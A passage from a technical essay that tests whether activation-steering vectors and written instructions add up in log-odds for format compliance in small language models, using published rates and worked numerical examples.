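In the equation, a vector that points towards the constraint can only make compliance more likely, so the equation cannot account for breakages in that case. But Braun and colleagues found that steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of their questions. A constant shift can therefore describe a vector's average effect without holding for every prompt.

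### Adding up the published averages

The format results for the four conditions allow a rough test of additivity, although neither Stolfo and colleagues nor Heyman and Vandeputte published this calculation. In Phi-3, compliance was 11.9% with neither text nor vector and 30.1% with the vector alone. The vector therefore multiplied the odds of compliance by

$$\frac{0.301/0.699}{0.119/0.881} \approx 3.2,$$

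which is a shift of 1.16 in log-odds. With the text alone, compliance was 72.5%, which gives odds of 2.64. Multiplying these by 3.2 gives odds of 8.4, or 89% compliance. The same calculation for all four models, using either the reported or the reproduced rates, gives:

| Model | Predicted | Reported | Predicted from reproduction | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 89 | 78.6 | 89 | 81.7 |
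| Gemma 2 2B | 88 | 76.1 | 92 | 79.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 78 | 63.7 | 85 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95 | 86.6 | 95 | 88.7 |

Every prediction is 7 to 22 points too high. In Phi-3, the vector's effect was 1.16 without the text but only 0.33 with it (0.53 in the reproduction). In Gemma 2 9B, its effect fell from 1.15 without the text to 0.08 with the text (from 1.24 to 0.27 in the reproduction).

### Why the shortfall does not refute the model

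Effects measured on averages over prompts of different difficulty may not add up, even if the effects on each prompt do. In this invented example, the text shifts the log-odds by 5 and the vector shifts them by 1.5 on every prompt. Three quarters of the prompts start at log-odds of −1.5 and the rest at −8.

| Prompts | Neither | Vector only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier three quarters | 18.2% | 50.0% | 97.1% | 99.3% |
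| Harder quarter | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.7% | 18.2% |
| **All** | 13.7% | 37.5% | 74.0% | 79.1% |

The averages resemble those of Phi-3. For the bottom row, the calculation predicts 92% compliance when the text and vector are used together, but the actual figure is 79%. The vector alone does well on the easier prompts, but the text alone already works on nearly all of those. On the harder prompts, even using both is usually not enough.

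Stolfo and colleagues chose the layers separately for prompts with and without the instruction, so the vectors also differed between the two settings. In Phi-3 and Gemma 2 9B, none of the twelve format types had its vector at the same layer in both. Gemma's vector for all capitals, for example, acted at layer 28 without the instruction and at layer 8 with it. Four of Gemma's types, including lowercase and "no commas", were steered only when the instruction was absent, so steering could not add to the instruction's effect.

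The target-projection formula is another reason to expect the combined effect to be smaller than the sum of the separate effects, because the written instruction weakens the push. In the earlier invented example, the push fell from 18 to 3. If the shift in log-odds is proportional to the push, a vector that adds 1.16 to the log-odds without the text would add only 0.19 with it. For Phi-3, this would give 76% compliance when the text and vector are used together, a little below the measured rates.

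The constant vectors that Heyman and Vandeputte trained on successful answers allow a cleaner comparison, because their strength doesn't depend on the text and they apparently acted at the same layer in both settings. The table shows percent compliance for the single-layer version trained on outputs, with predictions made in the same way.

| Model | Vector only | Predicted with text | Measured with text |
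|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.6 | 72 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.7 | 67 | 74.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.0 | 84 | 77.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.4 | 88 | 91.5 |

In three of the four models, the prediction is now too low. A mix of easy and difficult prompts can cause this error as well. Suppose 12% of the prompts start at log-odds of 5 because their answers nearly always comply by accident, while the rest start at −6. A vector that adds 1 to the log-odds raises average compliance only from 12.1% to 12.6%. A written instruction that adds 7 brings the difficult prompts up to 1, and adding the same vector then raises average compliance from 76% to 90%. The calculation from averages would predict 77%.

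Since mixing prompts can push the prediction off in either direction, these averages can neither refute the model nor confirm it. A proper test would keep the layer and strength fixed and sample many answers to each prompt in all four conditions. If the shifts add up, then for each prompt

$$L_{\text{both}} - L_{\text{text}} - L_{\text{vector}} + L_{\text{neither}} = 0,$$

apart from sampling error. Prompts whose answers always pass or always fail would have to be left out, because their log-odds are infinite.

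### What the equation leaves out

The linear relationship fails when steering is too strong. Bigelow and colleagues found that with very strong vectors, the probability of the persona's answer returned to about 50%, which is chance, even after many examples. The strength at which this happened varied between datasets.

Xu and colleagues handle this by separating preference, the tendency towards a concept, from utility, the ability to give a coherent answer to the task. In their analysis, the probability of an answer that expresses the concept is the product of the two:

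$$P(\text{answer expresses the concept}) = P(\text{utility})\times P(\text{preference}).$$

Utility was highest with little or no steering and fell as the strength grew in either direction. The researchers suggest that strong steering moves activations away from their usual region, so later layers can't process them reliably. Suppose stronger steering raises preference from 62% to 88% but lowers utility from 95% to 60%. The share of answers that are both useful and express the concept then falls from 59% to 53%, even though an equation with preference alone would predict an improvement.

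Compliance in a long answer also depends on many choices. Suppose an answer has 50 places where a comma could occur, and the model avoids it with a probability of 98% each time. If the choices are independent, only 36% of answers have no commas. A vector that shifts the log-odds by 1.5 at each place raises the probability of avoiding a comma to 99.5% and the share of comma-free answers to 80%. The log-odds of a comma-free answer rise by 1.9, so the size of the vector's effect depends on whether one measures tokens or whole answers. The calculation also assumes an equal effect at every place, but the effects of written instructions on personality traits varied widely from token to token.

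The equation also has only two outcomes, the behaviour and its absence. This is too few for constraints that take a value, such as the number of sections to write. A vector for "multiple sections" may raise the odds that the model writes sections without changing the odds that it writes the number the prompt asks for.
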